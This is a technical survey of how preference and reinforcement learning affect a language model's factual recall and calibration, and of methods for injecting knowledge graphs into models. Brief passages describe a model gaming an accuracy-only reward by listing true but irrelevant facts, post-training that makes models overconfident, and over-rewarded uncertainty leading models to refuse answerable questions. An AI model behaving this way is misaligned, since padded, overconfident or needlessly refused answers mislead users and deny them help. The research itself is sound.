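### Where the formula stops applying

The derivation assumes that the model can set its probabilities for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding "Canberra" for one question also changes its answers to questions outside the training set. The formula cannot predict these changes. They may disturb existing knowledge, as new facts can in instruction tuning, or improve recall in general.

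The formula also assumes that the model samples its own answers, which DPO does not require. If the preferred answer came from another source, the loss still falls when the model makes it more probable, so preference data can add new facts to the weights much as example answers do.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the right and wrong answers, so the model can widen the gap by raising the probability of the right answer or lowering that of the wrong one. Liu and colleagues report that when the right answer is very improbable, DPO mostly lowers the wrong one. They trained and tested on the same question sets, so their scores measure how well the models absorbed answers supplied from outside. On PopQA, DPO alone reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 13.1 to 9.7 per cent, and the share of questions with the right answer among the model's 50 most likely candidates fell from 32 to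 18 per cent. Ordinary next-token training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 30.0 per cent, and combining the two losses raised it to 37.7. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the combination raised the share of questions with the right answer among the candidates from 42 to 84 per cent. These results are good evidence that training on supplied answers stored facts, but much of the improvement came from the next-token loss.

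On another set of questions, built from Wikidata, DPO alone raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 27.6 to 54.4 per cent. The right answer was among the model's candidates for 74 per cent of the questions before training, but only 63 per cent afterwards. DPO could therefore have produced the whole gain without adding knowledge, by reordering answers that were already likely under the model.

The labels themselves carry very little information. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and less when the outcome was predictable, so a million comparisons convey at most a million bits. At 9.3 bits per fact, the figure for Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, that would be enough to specify about 107,000 facts if the labels conveyed nothing else. By the same measure, a 7-billion-parameter model can store about 1.5 billion facts. Any further factual knowledge in preference data has to come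 from the text of the answers.

### Rewarding correct answers instead of preferred ones

The clearest test of whether reinforcement learning improves recall uses no human preferences. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, using another language model to check each answer against the known one. Their results apply to training that rewards only correctness, and may not hold for ordinary RLHF, where labellers also reward tone, length and confidence.

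The researchers started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer short factual questions without writing out their reasoning. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers removed every test question about the same fact as a training question.

They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method. For each training question the model writes a group of answers, here five, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

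advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of five answers is right, it gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

Yang and colleagues compared this with three other methods. Supervised training used the correct answers as examples. Rejection fine-tuning let the model answer, kept a correct answer when there was one and trained on it, then repeated the process with the updated model. DPO paired the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong one. The table gives accuracy on the test questions, averaged over the three models:

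| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Supervised | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

Reinforcement learning gave by far the largest gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but on PopQA it was only about one point ahead of supervised training. DPO improved results little on any of the three, although its pairs contained the correct answers. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning also raised the score of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.6 to 49.6 per cent. The gain on that benchmark also appeared when PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, was used instead of GRPO.

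Part of the measured gain probably comes from clearer answers. People checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, and found 56 of the first set and 64 of the second correct, a gain of 8 points. The judge model accepted only 45 and 59, a gain of 14 points. It never accepted a wrong answer, but it missed fewer correct ones after training. The sample is small, and more than half of the measured gain also appears in the human count.

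### What repeated sampling shows

If a model gives the right answer with probability p each time, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with a 10 per cent probability will appear at least once in 16 attempts about 81 per cent of the time. Comparing pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) before and after training helps to distinguish an answer that has become more frequent from one the model could not produce before.

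On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap shrank as both were given more attempts, and at 256 the original models had nearly caught up. The original models could therefore already produce most of the answers that training brought out, though with low probability.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for individual questions. They sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original model, then looked at the questions where its most probable answer was wrong. On these, the trained model answered correctly about 52 per cent of the time when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84 per cent of the time when it had appeared in at least 65.

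Among questions whose correct answer had not appeared in any of the 128 samples, the trained models still got 6 to 13 per cent right. Training cannot have supplied these answers directly, since the training data didn't contain the tested facts. The sampling probably missed some of them by chance. An answer with a probability of 0.5 per cent has an even chance of not appearing in 128 attempts, and one with a probability of 1 per cent is missed more than a quarter of the time. Better guessing may account for some of the other correct answers.

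All four methods failed on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions that the original models answered correctly only about 4 per cent of the time. The practical limit was sampling. With five answers in each of eight passes through the data, a model gets only 40 attempts at each training question. A right answer with a probability of 1 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in 40 attempts, while one with a probability of one in a million has a 0.004 per cent chance. The KL penalty cannot be the reason for the failure, because Yang and colleagues set β to 0.001, which by the formula would allow almost any change.

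SimpleQA cannot show whether the missing facts were absent from the weights or stored too weakly to be recalled. Training on the other question sets didn't help much with SimpleQA either, although it improved recall on those sets and generally transferred between them.

### Unlocking or learning?

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model recall facts it already stores and does not add new ones. The evidence favours this conclusion for the test questions but is less clear for the training questions.

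The most useful training questions were those that the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up only 18 per cent of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83 per cent of the full gain. Training on an equally large set of questions that the model usually answered correctly produced 31 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the correct answers were stored but suppressed, and that rewards strengthened them when they occasionally came up during training.

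A lucky guess would earn the same reward as a recalled fact. If the model guesses at random among 500 possible answers, it has about an 8 per cent chance of giving the right answer at least once in 40 attempts, and training then reinforces that answer. If this happens often enough, the model learns the fact. Reinforcement learning can therefore store new facts in principle, but only those the model happens to guess. This cannot explain the improvement on the test questions, which covered other facts.

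Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated storage from access more directly. They took questions that Qwen3-8B had failed three times and searched a large text collection for places where each question's subject and answer appeared together. They trained the model on questions where the pair never appeared, so the model had probably never seen it, and tested the model on questions where the pair appeared often. The two sets also covered different relations, so the model couldn't transfer a pattern such as the likely answers to questions about birthplaces.

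Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the frequent facts from 0 to 10.1 per cent, compared with 0.96 per cent for supervised training on the same data. The model would have answered some of the questions correctly on a fourth attempt anyway, but the supervised result suggests that this effect is small. The search could only estimate what Qwen3's pretraining data contained. Still, training on rare facts is unlikely to have taught the model unrelated common ones, so the gain is strong evidence of better access to facts it had already learned.

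The two groups disagree about which part of reinforcement learning matters. Yang and colleagues credit both the use of fresh answers from the model and the penalty for wrong ones, together, because rejection fine-tuning, which has no penalty, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty added almost nothing. When they trained the model on its own correct answers and generated new ones for every batch, it reached 9.6 per cent, statistically no different from the 10.1 per cent of full reinforcement learning. With one fixed set of correct answers, it reached only 2.4 per cent.

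Differences in how often the model generated new answers may explain part of the disagreement. In Yang's rejection fine-tuning, it did so only once per pass through the data. When Zhang and colleagues slowed reinforcement learning to the same rate, accuracy fell from 10.1 to 7.7 per cent. Both sets of results count against training on a fixed set of answers, which is how developers often use DPO.

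Results are more mixed for skills such as mathematics and tool use. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one mathematics run in which reinforcement learning improved pass@1 by about two percentage points but reduced pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. The model had become more reliable but less varied. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the reverse on one type of task, where the trained agent was slightly worse with a single attempt but four points better with 64. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stay ahead as the number of attempts grows, across several algorithms and base models.

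The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce.

These findings are compatible with Yang's because an agent can build a new solution from steps it already knows, but it cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthplace, in the same way. An increase in pass@k on agent tasks is therefore evidence of a new skill or a new combination of old ones, but little evidence of new factual knowledge.

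### Training a model to reason towards a fact

Yang and colleagues prohibited written reasoning, but most current models can reason before they answer. Reasoning helps even with simple facts that need no deduction. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. With reasoning on, the models found more correct answers at every number of attempts up to 100, and in some cases nearly twice as many. The weights were the same in both settings, so 100 failed attempts without reasoning do not show that a model lacks a fact. Some stored knowledge may never appear in answers given without reasoning.

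Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA was 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent without reasoning. The content of the reasoning matters more. The researchers took the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the gain. Relying on these facts is risky because the model supplies them itself, and final answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained invented ones.

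Reasoning helps far less with facts a model has not stored. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered only 5 to 15 per cent of the facts that failed their storage test.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether training could improve the reasoning that models use to recall knowledge. They suspected it could, because models had learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved the recall of four reasoning models by an average of 0.8 points but did not generally help with mathematics.

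They then trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, with a reward that depended mainly on the final answer. Exact matches with the reference answer rose by 27 points, from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent. Much of this gain came from formatting. When another model first extracted the answer from each response, the improvement was 9.9 points, from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. Supervised training on the model's own correct reasoning reached 63.8 per cent.

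The benefit carried over to Natural Questions, where accuracy rose by 4.2 points, but the 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt could not identify a clear improvement in the reasoning. The reasoning was slightly longer on average, but where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, the right answer often just appeared earlier. This looks more like Yang's result than a new way of searching memory.

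Zhang and colleagues make a stronger case that models can learn to search their stored knowledge when the facts belong to a hierarchy. Asked what medical code 57.95 means, a reasoning model worked from the chapter to the range of codes and then to the procedure, replacement of a urinary catheter. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 24 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without such reasoning. When the prompt told both models to go through the hierarchy step by step, the gap fell to 7.5 points. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so DeepSeek-V3 must already have stored much of what it had failed to recall. But the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

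### When the preference is for true answers

Better recall of single facts doesn't guarantee accurate long answers. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 8 points on PopQA, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that 44.7 per cent of R1's claims in long answers were correct, compared with 55.0 per cent of V3's. A question with a one-word answer tests whether the model can recall one fact. In a long answer, the number of claims isn't fixed, and the model may make some it cannot support.

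Training on ordinary preference data can make seriously inaccurate answers more common. Chaduvula and colleagues applied standard DPO to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the rate of such answers rose in five of them. In Qwen2-7B, it rose from 18.2 to 23.8 per cent.

Their remedy, F-DPO, adds a true-or-false label to each answer. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, F-DPO swaps them. For every pair with one true and one false answer, it also requires a wider gap in probability before the loss becomes small. F-DPO reduced the rate in Qwen2-7B to 8.2 per cent and brought six of the seven models below their starting rates. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, whose rate rose from 9.8 to 14.2 per cent with standard DPO and was still 11.6 per cent with F-DPO.

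GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases or errors. Qwen2.5-14B also improved on TruthfulQA, an outside test of common misconceptions, rising from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent on questions with one correct option. Choosing a true statement from a list is easier than producing it, so neither test shows that the models had stored new facts.

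Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it wrote long factual answers. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web searches. The full reward for an answer with T claims, F of them supported, was

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. Its last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the new answer to the original model's.

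| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO made the answers almost as accurate as GRPO did, but it also made them much less helpful. DPO's preference pairs were based on accuracy but not relevance, whereas the GRPO reward covered both, so the comparison reflects the choice of what to reward as much as the choice of algorithm.

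When Chen and colleagues rewarded only accuracy and detail, 74.5 per cent of claims were supported, but the judge preferred the new answers in only 36.9 per cent of cases. The model had learned to include true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law.

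With the relevance reward, unsupported claims fell from about 22 to 11 per answer while supported claims rose, so the model had learned to do more than omit uncertain claims. Because the reward didn't supply the correct claims, the additional supported ones probably came from facts the model had already learned. Some may also be safer, more general statements, which the count doesn't distinguish from specific ones.

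### What happens to confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with 70 per cent confidence are correct 70 per cent of the time. Researchers can read confidence from the probability the model gives an answer, or ask the model to state it. To measure miscalibration, they usually group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

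Pretraining encourages good calibration because the next-token loss penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this reasoning from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Its theory predicts calibration for models trained with this loss, including through supervised fine-tuning, but gives no reason to expect it after RLHF or DPO.

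The formula for the optimum shows how preference training can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. If the reward model gives that answer a reward of 1 and the others 0, then with β = 0.3 its probability rises to about 98 per cent. The answer hasn't changed, so the model is still right only 60 per cent of the time. Reward models may score answers this way, because earlier work found that they often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

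*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their post-trained versions. Average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 68 to 73 per cent after post-training, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 to 22 percentage points. The chat format was not the main cause, since most of the increase remained without it.

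Stated confidence was worse, with an average gap of 39 points for base models and 61 for post-trained models in the chat format. The models had to give a separate percentage for each of the four options, including the wrong ones. Post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from a user, by 18 points on average when they gave a percentage. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to get a more realistic estimate.

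These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they cannot show how much of the damage comes from learning from preferences. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared supervised training, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3-4B, using the same data. Supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO made calibration worse. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO was on average 3 per cent more accurate than supervised training but left the model as overconfident as before.

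Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events. GRPO pushed the predictions to the extremes, with an average calibration error of 0.24. The error was below 0.01 with PPO, and also with GRPO when the researchers left out the division by the group's standard deviation. That division caused the overconfidence in this experiment, but a reward for confident language could cause it with any algorithm.

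Preference training can also improve how models express confidence if the pairs are designed for it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested corrected versions of PPO and DPO that made models state high confidence less often. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) built DPO pairs in which both responses make much the same claims but with different confidence, so the training signal is mostly about confidence. The preferred response is less confident in false claims and more confident in true ones. For reinforcement learning, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) separates the training signal for confidence from the one for correct answers, and reports a more balanced spread of stated confidence than with GRPO. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses supervised training at an earlier stage, on confidence levels calculated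 from the model's own repeated answers, and reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks.

Developers have had little incentive to use such methods because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Guessing can therefore only help a model's score. But if uncertainty is rewarded too generously, a model may refuse questions it could have answered. Training a model to decline to state information does not delete that information from its weights. A lower score after such training may mean only that the model answers less often, so researchers need to count refusals separately from wrong answers before they call the difference factual forgetting.

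## Injecting knowledge graphs into a model

A knowledge graph is a network of triples in which each entity is a node and each relation is a labelled link between two nodes. Wikidata, for example, contains the triple (*Pulp Fiction*, award received, Palme d'Or). In *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (2020), Agarwal, Ge and colleagues turned all of Wikidata's English triples, then about 45 million, into text.

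Graphs are attractive because they record facts that ordinary text may rarely mention. *K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that paracetamol can treat a cold, which a model needs many passages of text to learn but a graph records in one triple. Getting triples into a network built to read text is difficult. Developers have tried merging them into the model's internal states, training extra layers on them, using them as training text, and storing them where the attention layers can look them up.

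### Entity vectors merged with text

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, started from BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in masked words and mostly serves to classify text, not write it. They first converted a graph of 5 million entities and 24 million triples into vectors, using a method called TransE. It adjusts the vectors until, for each triple,

subject + relation ≈ object

Adding the vectors for *Pulp Fiction* and "award received" should therefore give a vector close to the one for the Palme d'Or. The triple influences where these vectors lie, as does every other triple about the film or the prize, but it has no entry of its own.

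Consider the sentence "Quentin Tarantino won the Palme d'Or in 1994 for Pulp Fiction". A separate program finds the names and matches them to entities in the graph. In the upper half of the network, ERNIE then combines the text vector w at the start of each name with the entity's vector e:

h = f(W₁w + W₂e + b)

W₁, W₂ and b are learned, and f is a fixed non-linear function. The model uses h to compute a new text vector and a new entity vector for the next layer. Training hides some of the matches between names and entities, and the model has to choose the right entity from those in the sentence. The model also continues BERT's usual training on Wikipedia. Training changes the rest of the network but leaves the original TransE vectors fixed.

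On FewRel, which tests whether a model can name the relation between two entities in a sentence, ERNIE had an F1 score of 88.3 and BERT 84.9. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Zhang and colleagues had removed FewRel's facts from the graph before training, so ERNIE could not have gained by storing them. The entity vectors probably helped by indicating what kind of thing each entity is, since a film and a prize can be related in only a few ways. When the researchers fine-tuned ERNIE without these vectors, it scored 85.8, so most of the gain depended on supplying them with each sentence.

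Removing one fact from ERNIE is difficult. A developer can stop supplying the vector for *Pulp Fiction*, but this withholds everything the graph contributed about the film. To remove only the fact about the prize, the developer would have to recalculate the vectors without that triple and probably retrain the layers that use them. Even then, the model might have learned about the prize from Wikipedia.

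### A separate network beside the model

*K-Adapter* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) injects knowledge while keeping the model's original weights fixed. It attaches a network of 42 million parameters, called an adapter, to RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT with 355 million parameters. The adapter takes RoBERTa's internal states at three depths as input, and later tasks use the output of both networks.

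The adapter learned from 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences matched to Wikidata triples. For the sentence about Tarantino, with *Pulp Fiction* and the Palme d'Or as the two entities, it would have to identify the relation as "award received". The sentence already states the fact, so the adapter doesn't have to store it, and the task mainly rewards recognising how text expresses a relation. ERNIE's training has a similar weakness, since the right entity is always one of the few in the sentence.

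Wang and colleagues trained a second adapter on grammar, using sentences labelled to show which words depend on which. The table compares F1 scores on three tasks. In the question-answering task, the model picks out the answer from retrieved passages.

| Model | Entity types (FIGER) | Questions (Quasar-T) | Relations (TACRED) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa | 77.8 | 48.8 | 71.3 |
| With an adapter given no knowledge | 77.9 | – | – |
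| With the factual adapter | 80.4 | 52.9 | 71.9 |
| With the grammar adapter | 79.2 | 52.4 | 72.0 |

The second row shows that extra parameters alone made almost no difference. But the grammar adapter produced about half of the factual adapter's gain on entity types and nearly all of it on questions, so much of the benefit did not depend on injecting facts.

A fill-in-the-blank test gives more direct evidence about stored facts. The factual adapter raised accuracy from 4.8 to 7.0 per cent on one set of questions and from 27.1 to 29.1 per cent on another. The second set came from the same collection of triples as the adapter's training data, so the two-point gain looks small. The large version of BERT, with no injected knowledge, scored 33.9 per cent on that set.

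Detaching the adapter removes everything it learned and, if nobody has fine-tuned RoBERTa in the meantime, restores the original model. Removing only the fact about the prize for *Pulp Fiction* would require retraining the adapter or editing its weights.

### Triples as training text

A simpler approach is to turn the graph into text and train on it. Agarwal and colleagues generated this text with T5, a Google model that reads one text and writes another. They first trained T5 on Wikipedia sentences matched to triples, but it then added claims that weren't in the triples. Given only the wrestler Neff Maiava's dates of birth and death, it described him as "an Albanian actor", probably because Wikipedia usually gives an occupation alongside such dates. A short second round of training on cleaner examples reduced the problem. The resulting corpus, KELM, contains about 18 million sentences, each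 covering up to five triples. Human raters gave a sample of 200 sentences an average of 4.36 out of 5 for faithfulness to the triples.

Agarwal and colleagues tested KELM as a set of documents for a model that searches for relevant text before it answers. Adding raw triples to the model's Wikipedia documents raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 38.8 to 40.3 per cent, and adding KELM sentences instead raised it to 41.5 per cent. A developer can delete a fact from such documents at any time. However, the experiment provides little evidence about what a model can store in its weights.

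Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SKILL*, tested storage by training T5 on the triples and then asking questions without any documents. An input might be "Pulp Fiction, award received" followed by a blank, which the model had to fill with "Palme d'Or". In other examples the subject was missing, so training covered both directions of the link, unlike ordinary next-token prediction. A second version used KELM sentences with the same facts. Ordinary web text made up half of the training data in both, and a control model trained only on web text. All versions were then fine-tuned on each set of questions. The table shows exact-match accuracy for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters:

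| Additional training | FreebaseQA | WikiHop | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.0% | 24.8% | 42.2% | 32.3% |
| Web text only | 44.1% | 22.2% | 41.0% | 31.1% |
| Web text and triples | 47.3% | 27.7% | 43.5% | 32.7% |
| Web text and sentences | 45.9% | 26.3% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

Training on triples worked at least as well as training on sentences, so the model did not need fluent text to learn from the graph. The gains were largest on FreebaseQA and WikiHop, where most answers are in Wikidata. Comparison with the web-text control overstates the gains, because training on more web text made this model worse. Training on triples improved on the original model by 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points.

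The modest gains are unsurprising because, judging by the training figures, the model went through the 36 million triples only about 1.4 times. When Moiseev and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter T5 for about 380 passes over a small graph of 135,000 film facts, its accuracy on questions that needed one triple rose from 24.5 to 71.5 per cent. The web-text control scored 23.5 per cent. This is good evidence that training on triples can store facts in a model's weights.

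Training on separate triples taught the model individual facts but did little to help it combine them. Accuracy rose only from 32.7 to 33.6 per cent on questions that needed two triples, such as who directed the films written by a given person, and from 42.3 to 43.4 per cent on those that needed three.

Once a model has learned a triple this way, the fact is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Deleting the triple from the training file does not change the finished model. To remove the fact, a developer has to retrain the model or try to alter the stored association directly.

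### Facts that attention can look up

*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) adds triples to a current chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, without changing its weights. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more the model takes in of the value vector paired with that key. KBLaM adds one key and one value for each triple, as if the triple were an extra token.

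1. A separate text encoder converts "The award received of Pulp Fiction" into a key and "Palme d'Or" into a value.
2. Learned matrices, called linear adapters, convert both into the form that each layer of Llama 3 uses.
3. When a user asks about the prize, the question's tokens compare their queries with the keys of all the triples as well as with earlier tokens.
4. The best-matching key brings its value into the model's internal state, which the model uses to write the answer.

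For the token at position n, the attention output is

yₙ = [Σₘ exp(q̃ₙ·k̃ₘ/√D) ṽₘ + Σᵢ exp(qₙ·kᵢ/√D) vᵢ] / [Σₘ exp(q̃ₙ·k̃ₘ/√D) + Σᵢ exp(qₙ·kᵢ/√D)]

The sums over m cover the triples, and those over i cover the prompt up to position n. The letters q, k and v stand for queries, keys and values, D is the length of these vectors, and a tilde marks the parts that KBLaM adds. With no triples, the formula reduces to ordinary attention. With very many triples, the sum over triples could outweigh the sum over the prompt, so KBLaM multiplies each triple's weight by 100/M, where M is the number of triples.

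Triples do not attend to each other, so the computing resources needed grow in proportion to the number of triples. KBLaM handled more than 10,000 triples on one graphics processor. When Wang and colleagues put the triples into the prompt as text instead, they ran out of memory beyond 200. *SR-KI* (2025) uses the same key-and-value design. *AtlasKV* (2025) needs resources that grow only with the cube root of the number of triples, so searching a thousand times as many triples takes about ten times the resources.

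KBLaM still needs training, but only for the adapters and an extra set of query weights. The researchers used invented facts and had GPT write descriptions unrelated to the names, so that the model couldn't guess the answers. When tested on new invented facts, KBLaM answered about as well as Llama 3 did with the triples in its prompt. Llama 3 could not answer sensibly without the triples, which shows that KBLaM's answers came from the injected content.

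Performance was worse on facts from Enron's emails, which were unlike the training data. Compressing a value into a fixed-length vector can also lose its exact wording. This matters little for a general description but could be a serious problem for a name such as "Palme d'Or" or for a number.

Deleting the vectors for a triple removes it, and replacing them updates it, both without retraining. The injected fact was never stored in the model's parameters, so deleting it does not remove anything Llama 3 learned about *Pulp Fiction* in pretraining.

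### How much of a graph a model takes in

The first injected models scored better than their base models, but this did not show that they had absorbed the graph. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, tried to measure what ERNIE and K-Adapter had taken in. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an entity's internal representation x and its surroundings in the graph g,

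MI(x; g) = KL(P(x, g) ‖ P(x)P(g))

Hou and colleagues define integration as the change from MI(x; g) to MI(h; g), where x and h are an entity's representations before and after injection, and g represents the entity's neighbours in the knowledge graph. The mutual information (MI) is zero if the representation reveals nothing about those neighbours.

To find out which triples account for the change, they trained a small network to convert each entity's old representation into its new one. The network can mix in the old representations of the entity's neighbours in the graph. If the best reconstruction of *Pulp Fiction*'s new representation includes some of the Palme d'Or's old one, the model has probably absorbed a link between them. The network gives the entity and its neighbours weights that sum to 1, and a triple counts as integrated if its weight is above 0.1.

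By this measure, ERNIE and K-Adapter each integrated fewer than 30 per cent of the triples. A breakdown for K-Adapter puts its overall figure at about 10 per cent. It integrated 17 per cent of "part of" triples and 11 per cent of birthplaces, but less than 0.01 per cent of birth and death dates. The number of sentences about a triple had almost no correlation with the triple's weight (−0.006), so having more sentences did not help.

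Hou and colleagues then retrained K-Adapter on only the tenth of its data that matched integrated triples. The retrained version had an F1 score of 75.95 on Open Entity, a test of identifying what type of thing a name refers to, compared with 75.94 for the full version. The other nine-tenths of the data had therefore added almost nothing on this task.

The percentages are less certain. The researchers chose the 0.1 threshold, and because the weights sum to 1, no more than nine neighbours of one entity can exceed it. A country with thousands of links will fail on nearly all of them whatever the model has learned, which may help explain why only 0.12 per cent of "country" triples passed. The method also ignores relation labels, so it cannot distinguish a birthplace from a place of death. And because it is designed to detect new links, a fact already stored in BERT or RoBERTa may not count.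 The result is good evidence that these models absorbed their graphs very unevenly, but it does not mean that they lacked 70 per cent of the facts.

### Random facts and pure noise

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the facts that matched each sentence with random facts from the same graph and checked whether the scores fell. In another version of the test, they injected random numbers.

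Liu and colleagues' K-BERT inserts triples from a knowledge graph directly into the input, turning "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing" into "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China". It marks the original word order and restricts which words can attend to each other, so that "China" affects "Beijing" but not "Apple". K-BERT adds the triples during fine-tuning and use, but not during pretraining, so anyone can edit the graph afterwards.

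The table shows F1 scores for K-BERT on finding names in medical and financial text, and for ERNIE on identifying entity types and relations. Each score for a model with injected knowledge is an average of five runs.

| System and task | No injection | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K-BERT, medical names | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| K-BERT, financial names | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
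| ERNIE, entity types (Open Entity) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| ERNIE, relations (TACRED) | 66.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 | – |

Random facts worked as well as matching ones in every row, and noise did only slightly worse. Fu and colleagues found similar results with three other systems. This is strong evidence that the content of the injected facts did not produce the gains on these tasks. The scores without injection come from earlier papers, so some of the apparent gain from noise may be due to differences in training.

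Fu and colleagues suggest that a large graph is too complex for a model to learn to use during a short fine-tuning stage, so the facts act as noise. Noise can help by keeping the model from fitting the training examples too closely. In support, they found that the advantage of matching facts over random ones tended to shrink as they added more triples for each name.

Another possible explanation is that the tasks don't require the injected facts. A model can usually find a disease name in a medical record from the surrounding words, whether or not it knows anything about the disease. Replacing the facts should then make little difference, even for a model that could use them well.

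As a remedy, Fu and colleagues replaced detailed facts with broad concepts from WordNet, a dictionary-like graph. WordNet has 117,000 concepts, while Wikidata has more than 80 million entities. For a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, they added only "Grumpy Cat cat animal". On FewRel, BERT scored 84.9 without added concepts. Matching concepts raised the score to 87.3 and random ones lowered it to 83.4, so the content of the added knowledge mattered here.

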